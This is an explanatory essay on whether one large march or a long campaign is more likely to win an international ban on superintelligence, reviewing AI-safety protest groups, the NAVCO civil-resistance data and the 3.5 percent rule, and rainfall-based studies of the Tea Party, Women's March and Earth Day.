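# Do single mass demonstrations or sustained campaigns move policy on AI risk?

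## The choice between one large march and a long campaign

Since 2023, groups mostly in Britain and the United States have held public protests to demand that governments slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, which they think could escape human control and cause human extinction. Several of these groups want an agreement between states, because a ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere. Some hope to get it through a single march so large that no politician could dismiss fear of AI as a fringe concern, while others want protests that repeat and grow over years, with lobbying in between.

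### The two positions

*Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* makes the fullest case for a single march. The post is by the designer of a web page for a march in Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge to come. The designer argues that a crowd of that size would strengthen the position of people in politics who already worry about AI but keep quiet, because they would know that they spoke for many others. The designer also argues that people will cross the country for one event that matters but feel tired in advance at the thought of several, and that famous supporters will do a big favour only once. On this view, a long-running movement against AI would also probably fill up with general hostility to technology companies, and politicians would discount it. The designer expects a protest of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000. Much of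 the argument depends on that guess, because if the smaller protest takes far less work, it becomes a sensible first step.

One reader replied that a march of 10,000 people would bring news coverage and recruits, so the next march could be larger. The reader cited Moscow in 2011, where a first rally against electoral fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and a second drew about twice as many, once people had seen that it was safe to attend. The designer answered, fairly, that a series of rallies that starts with 50,000 people is not an example of growth from a small start.

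PauseAI, a federation of national groups that campaigns for a global pause, says in its guide for organisers that even a protest with one participant can have a big impact if the press picks it up. The head of the British group reports in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that its largest protest grew from fewer than 50 people to about 300 in February 2026, and that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. If that rate held, the crowd would reach 100,000 in early 2031 and a million near the end of 2032. PauseAI UK's scenario for a march of a million people in Westminster also depends on a public shock. Protests keep doubling and new local groups form until an AI catastrophe short of extinction alarms millions of people, and volunteers already in place spread the call through their networks. In this scenario, the small protests matter mainly because they build the network.

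### Terms

A mass demonstration is a public gathering on one day, in one or more places, meant to show how many people hold a view. A sustained campaign is a planned series of actions by linked groups over months or years, aimed at a stated demand. Its target is the person or body with the power to grant that demand. Escalation means gradually increasing pressure on the target through larger, more frequent or more disruptive actions.

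Most campaigns include marches, so the real choice is between a march alone and a march within a campaign. Irreplaceable, an American group, called a one-day walkout for 20 October 2026, but its *Our Plan* runs to 2030: recruit in 2026, assemble a coalition of unions, parents and churches in 2027, press every candidate in the 2028 elections to take a position, push a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. The Ecologist's *Movement power* divides a campaign into direct action, escalation and absorption, which means drawing the people attracted by an action into lasting work. Organisers of a march alone have no plan for escalation and often none for absorption.

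### Four outcomes

When campaigners call a protest a success, they may mean that newspapers covered it, that public opinion moved, that elite opinion moved, or that the law changed. Elite opinion here means the views of legislators, officials, company leaders and others who make or shape decisions. A protest often achieves some of these results without the others.

Coverage is the easiest to win. The 300 people who marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026 got into *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent*. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes this sort of result to the subject being relatively new, an advantage that will wear off. Public opinion is harder to move, and a shift in it may not matter much, because a voter can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and then vote on the price of petrol. Elite opinion can shift without press coverage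 or a change in public opinion. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules.

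Researchers have measured the effects of protests on votes and survey answers much more often than on laws, because there are far more counties and survey respondents to compare than statutes. A finding that protests shift votes by a point or two is evidence about an early step toward policy change, but it doesn't show that the later steps follow.

### Three routes from the street to law

A demonstration can affect law by informing politicians, by moving votes, or by imposing costs on the target.

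Politicians do not know how many of their voters care about AI, or how strongly. Answering a poll takes almost no effort, while marching takes a day and perhaps a flight, so a crowd is evidence of strong feeling. How much politicians learn from it depends on what they expected. They would learn more from a crowd of 100,000 for a cause that seemed to have a few hundred followers than from a fifth crowd of that size. By the same logic, a poor turnout might count against the cause. The organisers of the Washington march set their threshold for this reason, writing in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the pledge page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small". A reader of the *Conditional Kickstarter* post doubted this, arguing that if tiny marches really damaged a cause, its enemies would stage them, which they seldom seem to do. The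 reader guessed that small events are not evidence about mass support either way, and have other uses.

A march can also affect policy through elections, but more slowly. It may persuade some onlookers, and it may bring together participants who later canvass, donate and vote. Legislators then change their position or lose their seats. This depends on the electoral calendar and on someone keeping in touch with the marchers until polling day, which is why the middle of Irreplaceable's plan falls in 2028.

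Strikes, boycotts, blockades and relentless lobbying work differently, by making refusal worse for the target than concession. PauseAI UK's head cites the American sugar lobby as a model, as described by a politician who got calls for five weeks from people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for the industry. *One Year of PauseAI UK* outlines a scenario with 20 volunteers in every constituency doing the same, and daily protests outside Downing Street after a serious AI accident. This kind of pressure ends when the action ends, so a target who expects the crowd to go home on Sunday evening can wait it out. A single march therefore applies such pressure only if the target believes that more action could follow.

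Much of the disagreement over tactics comes from different views of how protest influences legislators. If many legislators privately fear superintelligence and lack only the political cover to say so, one very large march might be enough. The case for a long campaign is much stronger if legislators are indifferent or the industry is pushing hard the other way, because they then have a reason to wait out a single day of protest.

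### Why the order of events proves little

In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, its sign-up page for the October walkout, Irreplaceable says that a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This implies that the march caused the change but gives no evidence that it did. Protests tend to grow when public opinion is already shifting, and whatever shifted opinion may also have influenced the government.

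Events in the autumn of 2026 show how easily a single protest can appear to have changed policy. Between 8 and 14 September, several people at the leading AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, warned publicly about the dangers of what they were building. Irreplaceable quoted those warnings to recruit for its walkout on 20 October. A month later, the American treasury secretary announced that the presidents of the United States and China had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the warnings had also reached officials, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 26 September, more than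 three weeks before the walkout.

Smaller claims have the same weakness. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for failing to uphold its safety commitments. The company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but so may the *TIME* article that broke the story, requests from the institute, or a decision the company had already taken. The bias can also understate a protest's effect, because people often march when they are losing, and a protest that softened a defeat will look like a failure.

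Selection bias makes matters worse, because people remember the protests that won or were followed by something large. One participant in the debate over the Washington march cited Greta Thunberg, who began the school climate strikes alone at 15, but conceded that nobody would have heard of her strike if it had gone nowhere. Nobody knows how many other teenagers sat outside a parliament with a sign and went home unnoticed, so her success cannot be used to estimate anyone else's chances. Listing every campaign of a given kind, including the failures, before looking at results would address the selection bias, but it would not show whether the campaigns caused the results.

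The best way to establish whether a protest caused a change is a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident, such as rain on the day, to separate the protest's effect from its causes. Suppose organisers plan the same protest in a thousand towns, and rain keeps people at home in some of them. If the rain is unrelated to the towns' politics, the two groups of towns were alike beforehand, and a later difference in votes or opinions is probably due to the difference in turnout. The rain must have changed attendance, and it must not have affected the outcome in any other way. The method also needs many places to compare, and it can't detect an effect that reached every town equally, for example through national television or a president's impression of the total turnout. The strongest evidence on one-day protests therefore concerns events spread over hundreds of towns. A single giant march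 in one capital allows no such comparison, so researchers have to rely on the record of what officials said and did.

### What the campaigners are asking for

The most detailed draft of the agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI UK generally defers to the institute on treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe.

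The agreement's central rule limits the computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be banned, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, exceeds it about fourfold by the proposal's estimate. To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onward, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. That many chips were worth around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites.

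A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year as methods improve. The draft therefore also bans some research, and governments would enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection. States that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

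A legislature can grant an ordinary demand for a law, but no single target can grant this one. An American president can open negotiations, but a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress would have to write the controls into domestic law. China's leaders face no competitive elections and do not tolerate independent political marches, so by any of the three routes, a march in Washington can affect decisions in Beijing only through the American government. Other countries with chips and engineers would have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two powers without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. PauseAI sees a shortcut in the supply chain for AI chips because a few firms hold monopolies there,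 and the industry would stop if one of them did. A government with power over such a firm would be a much more ordinary target, although it would have to act against its own national champion.

Campaigners also disagree about whether a national law is worth pursuing. The organisers of the Washington march call a ban within one country "not useful". In reply to the *Conditional Kickstarter* post, a critic argued that an American slowdown of a few months to a year could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment. The designer agreed that it would help somewhat but thought it would be harder to win than a worldwide ban, because most people would see it as giving up a lead for no reason. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would both ban superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and make it American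 policy to seek international agreements against its development anywhere.

The talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026 fall far short of the draft. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a line of communication, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the November understanding would work. Neither the channel nor the understanding limits what a company may train. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their full agreement does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures between states. A national campaign could push for some of those early stages, since Congress could require companies to report their chips and large training runs without waiting for China.

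## The civil resistance datasets and the 3.5 percent rule

The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes project, or NAVCO, is the best-known attempt to list protest campaigns that failed as well as those that succeeded. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan published its first dataset in 2011, and the popular claim that a movement wins once 3.5 percent of the population takes part comes from it. Every campaign in that dataset had a maximalist goal, meaning it sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Groups that want an AI treaty are asking for a policy change, mostly from governments they accept as legitimate, so much of NAVCO's evidence may not apply to them.

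### How NAVCO counts

The first version of the dataset covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign has a single entry, however long it lasted. For the movement that drove Ferdinand Marcos from power in the Philippines in 1986, Chenoweth and Stephan recorded a million participants. Chenoweth and Belgioioso point out in *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum* (2019) that this figure leaves out the changing turnout at hundreds of protests between 1983 and 1986.

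A campaign counts as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak. It must also have had "a discernible effect on the outcome", according to a condition quoted by Commons Library, an online collection for activists. The published success rates therefore depend on case-by-case judgements about whether the campaign caused the result. The one-year limit suits revolutions, which often end quickly, but it is a poor fit for treaties. If a march led governments to open talks and they signed an agreement three years later, it would count as a failure.

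Later versions add cases and detail. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) describes one that follows 389 campaigns year by year from 1945 to 2013 and corrects known coding errors in its predecessor. Another version records single days of protest in 26 countries between 1990 and 2012. The most recent covers 627 mobilisations from 1900 to 2021, according to the Ash Center's *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Tenth Session)*.

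### Success rates and their recent fall

Among the original 323 campaigns, about 53 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. "The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns," the opening chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's book, uses the Philippines to illustrate the gap. Communist guerrillas there fought for years without taking power before a reformist opposition united in 1985 and pursued a nonviolent strategy.

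Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 by merging NAVCO with a second dataset. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, 16 percent had limited success and 33 percent failed. Of the violent ones, 26 percent succeeded outright, 12 percent had limited success and 61 percent failed. These success rates for campaigns against governments can't be used to compare marches with longer campaigns, because a nonviolent campaign in NAVCO may include any mixture of strikes, boycotts, sit-ins and marches.

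Chenoweth's account of the recent decline is more relevant to that choice. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time after 2010. Violent ones did worse, at 8 percent. Average peak participation, the share of the population at a campaign's largest event, fell from 2.7 percent in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth considers whether governments have become better at suppressing dissent but blames the movements more. In this account, they rely too heavily on mass demonstrations, which social media makes easy to call at short notice, and neglect general strikes and other forms of non-cooperation that put more pressure on a government. They also tend to start protesting before they have an organisation that can plan, negotiate or keep going. More than half of the movements had a violent fringe in the 2010s, up from about a third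 in earlier decades.

This diagnosis is plausible, and supporters of a long campaign would hope it is right, but the evidence for it is mainly that several trends coincided. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, against 60 in the decade before. If the additional campaigns included more that were unlikely to succeed from the start, the success rate would have fallen even if nobody had changed tactics. A proper test would compare campaigns that relied on marches with similar campaigns that also used strikes.

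### Where 3.5 percent comes from

Chenoweth presented the rule in a TEDx talk in 2013. The rule built on a 1995 book by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who had proposed that 5 percent of a population could topple a government and that no opposition could mobilise more than that. To check the idea against NAVCO, one divides the number of people at each campaign's largest event by the country's population, then looks for a level above which no campaign failed. In the early data that level was 3.5 percent. People who only attended other protests, or who supported the movement from home, are not counted.

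Few campaigns have ever passed the 3.5 percent threshold, so the rule rests on few cases. They include Estonia's Singing Revolution, Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution and the fall of communism in Albania, all of which happened while Soviet power was collapsing. Governments that had lost their protector were easier to bring down, and people may have joined the protests partly because they could see that.

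Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, a BBC article that did much to spread the idea, reported that campaigns above the threshold had never failed. In April 2020, Chenoweth acknowledged in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that the 2011–2014 uprising in Bahrain had failed despite drawing more than 6 percent of the population. Brunei is the other usual counterexample. Chenoweth observed that both countries were small monarchies with powerful allies, Saudi Arabia for Bahrain and Britain for Brunei.

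The same paper describes the rule as a tendency in past movements and advises against treating it as a target. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Organisation, momentum, leadership and staying power probably matter as much as numbers, and movements often need them before they can reach that threshold.

Using the figure as a goal raises another problem. The movements in the data did not know about the rule, and most needed years of organising to assemble such crowds, so their turnout was a sign of strength they had already built. If organisers can now assemble the same crowds through social media alone, that turnout may indicate much less strength. Commons Library reports Chenoweth's own view that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately try to reach the threshold. The organisers of the "Hands Off" protests against President Trump in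 April 2025, for example, announced that they were working towards 3.5 percent and called change at that level inevitable.

A single peak figure leaves out most of what happened in Egypt's 2011 uprising, and so would an organiser who copied only the crowd in Tahrir Square. Television viewers saw that crowd and the fall of President Hosni Mubarak. Waging Nonviolence's *New data offers insights into the dynamics of nonviolent resistance* (2018) recounts that strikes also spread across the country in the days before he stepped down, and that protesters in smaller cities stormed police stations. Egyptians had already been protesting on and off since the early 2000s.

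### The arithmetic for AI

The United States has about 342 million people, so 3.5 percent of its population is about 12 million. The planners of the Washington march hope for 100,000 marchers, which is about 0.03 percent of the population. They would need 120 times as many to reach the threshold. Britain's threshold is about 2.4 million, so the march of a million people in PauseAI UK's scenario would come closer, at about 40 percent of the threshold.

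| Crowd | People | Share of national population |
|---|---|---|
| Planned march in Washington | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| PauseAI UK's scenario for Westminster | 1 million | 1.4% |
| "No Kings" protests across the US, October 2025 | nearly 7 million | 2% |
| The threshold in Britain | 2.4 million | 3.5% |
| The threshold in the United States | 12 million | 3.5% |

The "No Kings" protests against President Trump took place in many cities on the same day. They had a well-known opponent and the support of much of one political party, but still fell about 5 million people short of the American threshold. No campaign about AI is likely to approach that threshold without an enormous shock. The rule doesn't support the Washington march, but it doesn't count against it either, because the planners don't appeal to the rule and may need far fewer people to achieve their aim.

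### Disputes over the coding

In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin argues that NAVCO omits failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. Both omissions would make nonviolence look more effective relative to violence. Failed nonviolent uprisings are easy to miss because movements that collapse early leave fewer traces in the newspapers and histories researchers use to compile such lists. Anisin also argues that some of the revolutions NAVCO classifies as nonviolent owed a good deal to people who threw stones, wielded sticks and burned cars.

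Chenoweth and Shay have since widened the list and corrected errors, with little effect on the main result. The success rate for nonviolent campaigns fell from 53 to 51 percent, while the rate for violent campaigns stayed at 26 percent. This is a fair answer to the criticism about missing cases, although it can't rule out failures that nobody recorded. The criticism about classification is harder to answer. Chenoweth counts a campaign as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods, and about 40 percent of the campaigns in that group had a violent flank. Commons Library summarises Chenoweth's later work as finding that organised armed violence lowers a nonviolent movement's chances, while the effects of unarmed violence are more ambiguous. It is therefore uncertain how much of the campaigns' success was due to the peaceful crowds and how much to the disorder around them.

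### Momentum: size multiplied by frequency

Chenoweth and Belgioioso came closer to the question of one march or many. They borrowed the formula for momentum from physics, mass times velocity, and gave each term a political meaning:

*momentum = participants per 1,000 inhabitants × protest events in the past week*

Suppose a country has a million inhabitants. One protest of 12,000 people has a mass of 12 and, if the protest itself counts towards the week's total, a velocity of 1, so its momentum is 12. Twelve protests of 1,000 people within a week have a mass of 1 each and a velocity of 12, so the formula gives the same momentum. It also gives the same result whether the twelve protests draw the same 1,000 activists each time or 12,000 different people who turn out once each, although a politician who wanted to know how many voters cared would see a large difference.

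Chenoweth and Belgioioso's measure of momentum counts the events in the seven days *before* the day in question, so on a strict reading a march with no other protest in the preceding week scores zero, however large it is. Monthly protests would also score zero, because each one has dropped out of the count by the time the next takes place. High momentum requires several protests within days, so neither a single march nor a slow campaign over several years would achieve it.

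To test the idea, they examined nearly 300,000 country-days in Africa between 1990 and 2014 and found 24 on which a leader lost power by irregular means after dissidents had demanded it. The estimated probability of such an exit was more than three times as high at the highest level of momentum as at the lowest. Most of the effect appeared only at extreme levels, with more than 3.5 percent of the population taking part and over 160 events in a week. With 28 or fewer events a week, larger crowds did not raise the probability.

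The result is only a correlation, as Chenoweth and Belgioioso acknowledge, and crowds may grow because a leader is already losing power. In two of the three versions that left out riots, the association narrowly missed statistical significance, which lends some support to Anisin's suspicion about the role of disorder. Chenoweth and Belgioioso also did not test whether the effects of protest accumulate over months or years, which advocates of a long campaign need to know.

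In 19 of the 24 cases on their list, the military was the main actor in the leader's fall. One of these was the Egyptian army's removal of Mohamed Morsi, an elected president, in 2013. Protest can matter a great deal in such cases by persuading soldiers that a ruler will lose power, but a treaty on AI does not depend on whether the army changes sides.

### Friday protests and the value of surprise

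If people join protests when they expect the government to give way, large protests will tend to come before concessions even if they don't cause them. Butcher and Pinckney tried to remove this bias with a natural experiment. In mostly Muslim countries, Friday prayers bring people together and make it easier to start a demonstration, so protests are larger on Fridays. Governments have no obvious reason to be more or less willing to make concessions on Fridays, so any effect of the extra turnout should be due to size alone.

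Butcher and Pinckney (2022), in *Friday on my mind*, used NAVCO's daily data for 14 mostly Muslim countries, where the average protest drew about 16,000 people on Fridays and 7,800 on other days. In a simple comparison, larger protests went with more concessions, as earlier research had found. When they isolated the effect of Fridays on protest size, the relationship reversed. An increase from about 100 protesters to 12,000 lowered the estimated chance of a concession by 9.5 percentage points. They then used a different dataset on 34 countries and counted any conciliatory government action within three days. There, an increase from about 1,270 protesters to 27,180 lowered the estimated chance of such an action by 17 points.

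Those magnitudes cannot be right. Governments made concessions on only about 3 percent of protest days in the first dataset and 14 percent in the second, so neither rate could fall by as much as the estimates imply. The direction is more believable because it appears in both datasets, but it is still uncertain. The estimate loses statistical significance in the second dataset when concessions are counted over a week instead of three days, and in the first when the analysis covers only countries where Friday is a working day. Friday protests also averaged 1.8 deaths, compared with 0.2 for protests on other days. Butcher and Pinckney adjusted for this and for other differences, such as the presence of Islamist groups and strikes, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

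Butcher and Pinckney's estimate concerns only the additional people who protest because it is Friday, and they do not conclude that large protests are harmful in general. Governments can predict this extra turnout, so they learn little from it. Butcher and Pinckney contrast Bahrain, where an enormous movement came mostly from a Shia majority that the Sunni-led government already knew to be hostile, with Tunisia in 2011. The protests in Tunis never exceeded tens of thousands of people, but they brought together unions, women's organisations, youth groups and religious parties, and the president fled.

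*Unsurprising Protests* (Johansen, 2025) extends this reasoning. It argues that rulers in some authoritarian states learn in advance, from institutions that look democratic, how large the opposition is and what it wants, so they can withstand bigger protests without conceding. If so, crowds should be even less informative in a real democracy, where politicians have polls, elections and constituents' letters.

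For AI campaigners, this suggests that repeated marches are more likely to keep surprising officials if each one brings in new groups, such as churchgoers, trade unionists or voters from both parties. The Washington march has a different problem, because its pledge page shows the expected turnout in advance. Any surprise to politicians should come as the pledges accumulate, and the march itself would mainly confirm that people meant them.

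### From toppling governments to changing policy

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain, based part of its strategy on the 3.5 percent figure. Kyle Matthews objected in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020) that the underlying data mainly concern the overthrow of autocratic governments and do not apply to change in liberal democracies. Chenoweth largely agrees, and warns that the findings may not apply to reform movements whose goals differ from those of the campaigns in NAVCO.

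The 3.5 percent rule is hard to apply to policy demands because protest works differently when the goal is to change a policy rather than remove a government. A dictator depends on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and business owners, and a very large crowd can convince them to withdraw it. In Serbia in 2000, police refused to fire on demonstrators. An elected government doesn't need anyone to hold back a crowd, and it keeps its majority until the next election however many people march. Marching is also legal and fairly safe in a democracy, so each marcher demonstrates less commitment than someone who risks prison. For these reasons 3.5 percent might be too low a threshold for a policy demand, but it might equally be too high, because a government loses much less by giving up a policy than by giving up power. The NAVCO data can't be used to tell which, since they include no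 campaigns for ordinary policy changes.

Very large protests can move elected leaders too, and the best examples come from 2019. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Puerto Rico, which has little more than 3 million inhabitants, and the elected governor resigned. In Chile, protests that reportedly drew a million people, about 5 percent of the population, forced the government into long negotiations over its fiscal policy. But Puerto Ricans also stopped work, and Chileans were angry about austerity, which affected their daily lives. In both places, the government could grant much of what the protesters wanted without asking another country.

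One idea from this research, looking for the people whose cooperation the target needs, does seem to apply to AI. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions hurt white business owners until many of them pressed the government to negotiate with the African National Congress. AI companies depend on a fairly small number of engineers and on suppliers of chips, electricity and land. The company employees who endorsed the bill from Sanders and Casar are the nearest thing so far to defectors. Campaigners would have to find out what would persuade these people, and there is no particular reason to think the size of a crowd in Washington would do so.

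Researchers may eventually learn more about policy demands from a newer dataset. Chenoweth and Kang's *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* catalogues 2,734 episodes between 1955 and 2018, including campaigns for reform as well as revolutions. Each episode lasted more than a week and involved at least a thousand people. Researchers can use the dataset to compare longer and shorter campaigns for reform, but it excludes standalone one-day marches, so it cannot show whether the Washington plan would do better or worse than a campaign.

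## One-day protests measured by the weather: the Tea Party, the Women's March and Earth Day

The best causal evidence on one-day protests comes from three American events, each held in hundreds of towns at once: the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, the Women's March of 21 January 2017 and the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. For each event, economists compared places where the weather favoured a large turnout with places where it kept people away, and they mostly measured votes and attitudes. Only the Tea Party study tracked what legislators did, and none tested whether a protest caused a law to pass.

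### How the rainfall method works

The rainfall method is a natural experiment that relies on rain keeping people at home whatever their politics. Researchers check that rain on the day of the protest reduced attendance. They then compare later votes in places where it rained that day and places where it didn't, adjusting for how often it usually rains in each place, since rainy places may differ politically from dry ones. They estimate the effect per protester by dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance.

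Here is an example with invented numbers. Two hundred towns of 10,000 people each plan the same rally, and it rains in half of them. The dry towns average 100 protesters and the wet towns 50. At the next election, the party the protesters favour wins an average of 3,060 votes in the dry towns and 3,000 in the wet ones.

*votes per additional protester = (3,060 − 3,000) ÷ (100 − 50) = 1.2*

If the additional protesters would have voted for the party anyway, all of those votes came from other people.

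The difference of 60 votes is a fair estimate of the effect of dry weather if the rain fell on the towns more or less at random. The figure of 1.2 also depends on the assumption that rain affected votes only by changing how many people came, which economists call the exclusion restriction. If rain also cut the speeches short and spoiled the mood, some of the 60 votes came from better rallies rather than larger ones, and 1.2 is too high. The estimate also applies only to people whose attendance depends on the weather, who may be less committed than the average protester and perhaps better at persuading moderate friends.

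### The Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009

The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held its first large coordinated rallies on the day American tax returns were due. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) estimated that between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended nationwide. They compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 drier ones, adjusting for the usual chance of rain, region, population, income, unemployment, race and earlier election results.

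Rain cut attendance at the 2009 Tea Party protests roughly in half. It did not predict how the counties had voted in 2008, which supports the comparison, because rain in 2009 could not have affected an earlier election. After the protests, however, dry and rainy places differed in many ways. The intervals in this table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Difference in places without rain | 95% interval |
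|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the 2009 rallies | +0.08 points | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Share of population at the 2010 rallies | +0.07 points | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | +5.7 points | 0.8 to 10.6 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2010 | +1.6 points | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| House members' conservative voting score, 2010 (out of 100) | +4.3 points | 1.8 to 6.8 |

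Democratic votes barely changed, so the Republicans seem to have gained mainly by getting more of their supporters to vote. Each additional protester was associated with about 12.6 more Republican votes (interval roughly 4 to 21). Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies produced 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide. These two figures are inconsistent, because 12.6 votes for each of 440,000 to 810,000 protesters would come to between 5.5 and 10.2 million. The plain comparison of dry and rainy counties is safer than either, since it doesn't require assuming that rain affected votes only through attendance.

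The voting score comes from the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group that rates members of Congress on selected votes. In 2010 it used 24 votes, so the difference of 4.3 points amounts to about one more conservative vote per member that year. This change is small compared with the gap of about 85 points between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but sitting members made it before they faced the voters again. Democrats in dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire, but that estimate is based on only 12 retirements among the 256 Democrats in the sample.

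These results concern legislators' votes, and a few votes can change without changing whether a bill passes. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that much of the legislation would have passed regardless. Congress enacted President Obama's health-care law eleven months after the rallies, despite the movement's strong opposition.

### The Women's March of 21 January 2017

More than three million people joined the Women's March on the day after President Trump's first inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, tried to repeat the Tea Party analysis and found that rain did not reduce attendance. They then used an algorithm to search 50 measures of the weather for the best predictors of turnout. The algorithm selected temperature, and counties that were unusually warm for January had smaller marches. Larreboure and González suggest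 that people found other things to do outdoors. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

The main outcome was the vote in the 2018 House elections across 2,940 counties. Where an additional 1 percent of the population had marched, women candidates won 9.6 percentage points more of the vote, with an interval of about 3 to 16. Women in both parties gained, but the overall Democratic share did not change, so the march seems to have helped women candidates without helping the party most of its supporters would have preferred. The gains went mainly to white women, and the estimated share for African American women fell.

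Voters can support a woman only if one is on the ballot, so the result may partly reflect which districts had women running. Moresi, in *The Impact of the 2017 Women’s March on Female Political Representation*, used distance from the protests instead of the weather and found a different result. More conservative women entered Republican primaries near the protests, but this did not lead to election wins. Democratic women ran and won in greater numbers whether or not they were near a protest. If the march helped them, it did so nationally, which a local comparison cannot detect.

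Larreboure and González also report that the march raised turnout in 2018, by 1.5 percentage points for each additional 1 percent of the population marching. But after adjustment for demographics, the temperature on the day of the march also predicts turnout in November 2016, two months before the march, with a coefficient of the same size. The algorithm could select earlier turnout as a control, which would reduce the problem, but the 2016 result is still a reason to trust the turnout finding less. The result for women's vote share passes the same check.

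The paper's comparison with the Tea Party is also misleading. Larreboure and González describe their estimate for women and minority candidates together as remarkably similar to the Tea Party's effect on the Republican vote share, but the Tea Party figure they cite measures votes as a percentage of the whole population. The comparable Tea Party figure for vote share is about 19, while their estimate is 13.

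### Earth Day 1970

Between 20 and 25 million Americans, about a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. Besides the marches, schools and towns held lectures, planted trees and picked up litter. Few people observed the day again until 1990, so the 1970 event is a good test of what a single occasion can do. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) compared places that had more rain than usual that day with places that had less, then followed them for two decades.

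The data on attitudes come from national surveys from 1977 to 1993 that asked whether the country was spending too little on the environment. The effect is clearest among the roughly 5,000 respondents who had been under 20 on Earth Day. About 74 percent of them answered "too little", and an additional 4 millimetres of rain that day lowered this share by about 3 percentage points, with an interval of roughly half a point to 5 points. Among respondents of all ages, the effect disappears with the full set of controls.

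Hungerman and Moorthy also looked for effects on pollution and health. Places with more rain on Earth Day in 1970 had more carbon monoxide over the following years, but this estimate loses statistical significance with the full controls. Four other pollutants showed no effect, as they had expected, because those pollutants can drift in from far away. The result for birth defects is statistically much stronger but harder to believe. Ten additional millimetres of rain that day was associated with a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the share of babies born with abnormalities in the 1980s, when the usual rate was around 1 percent. Hungerman told the American Economic Association that the size and duration of the effects surprised him.

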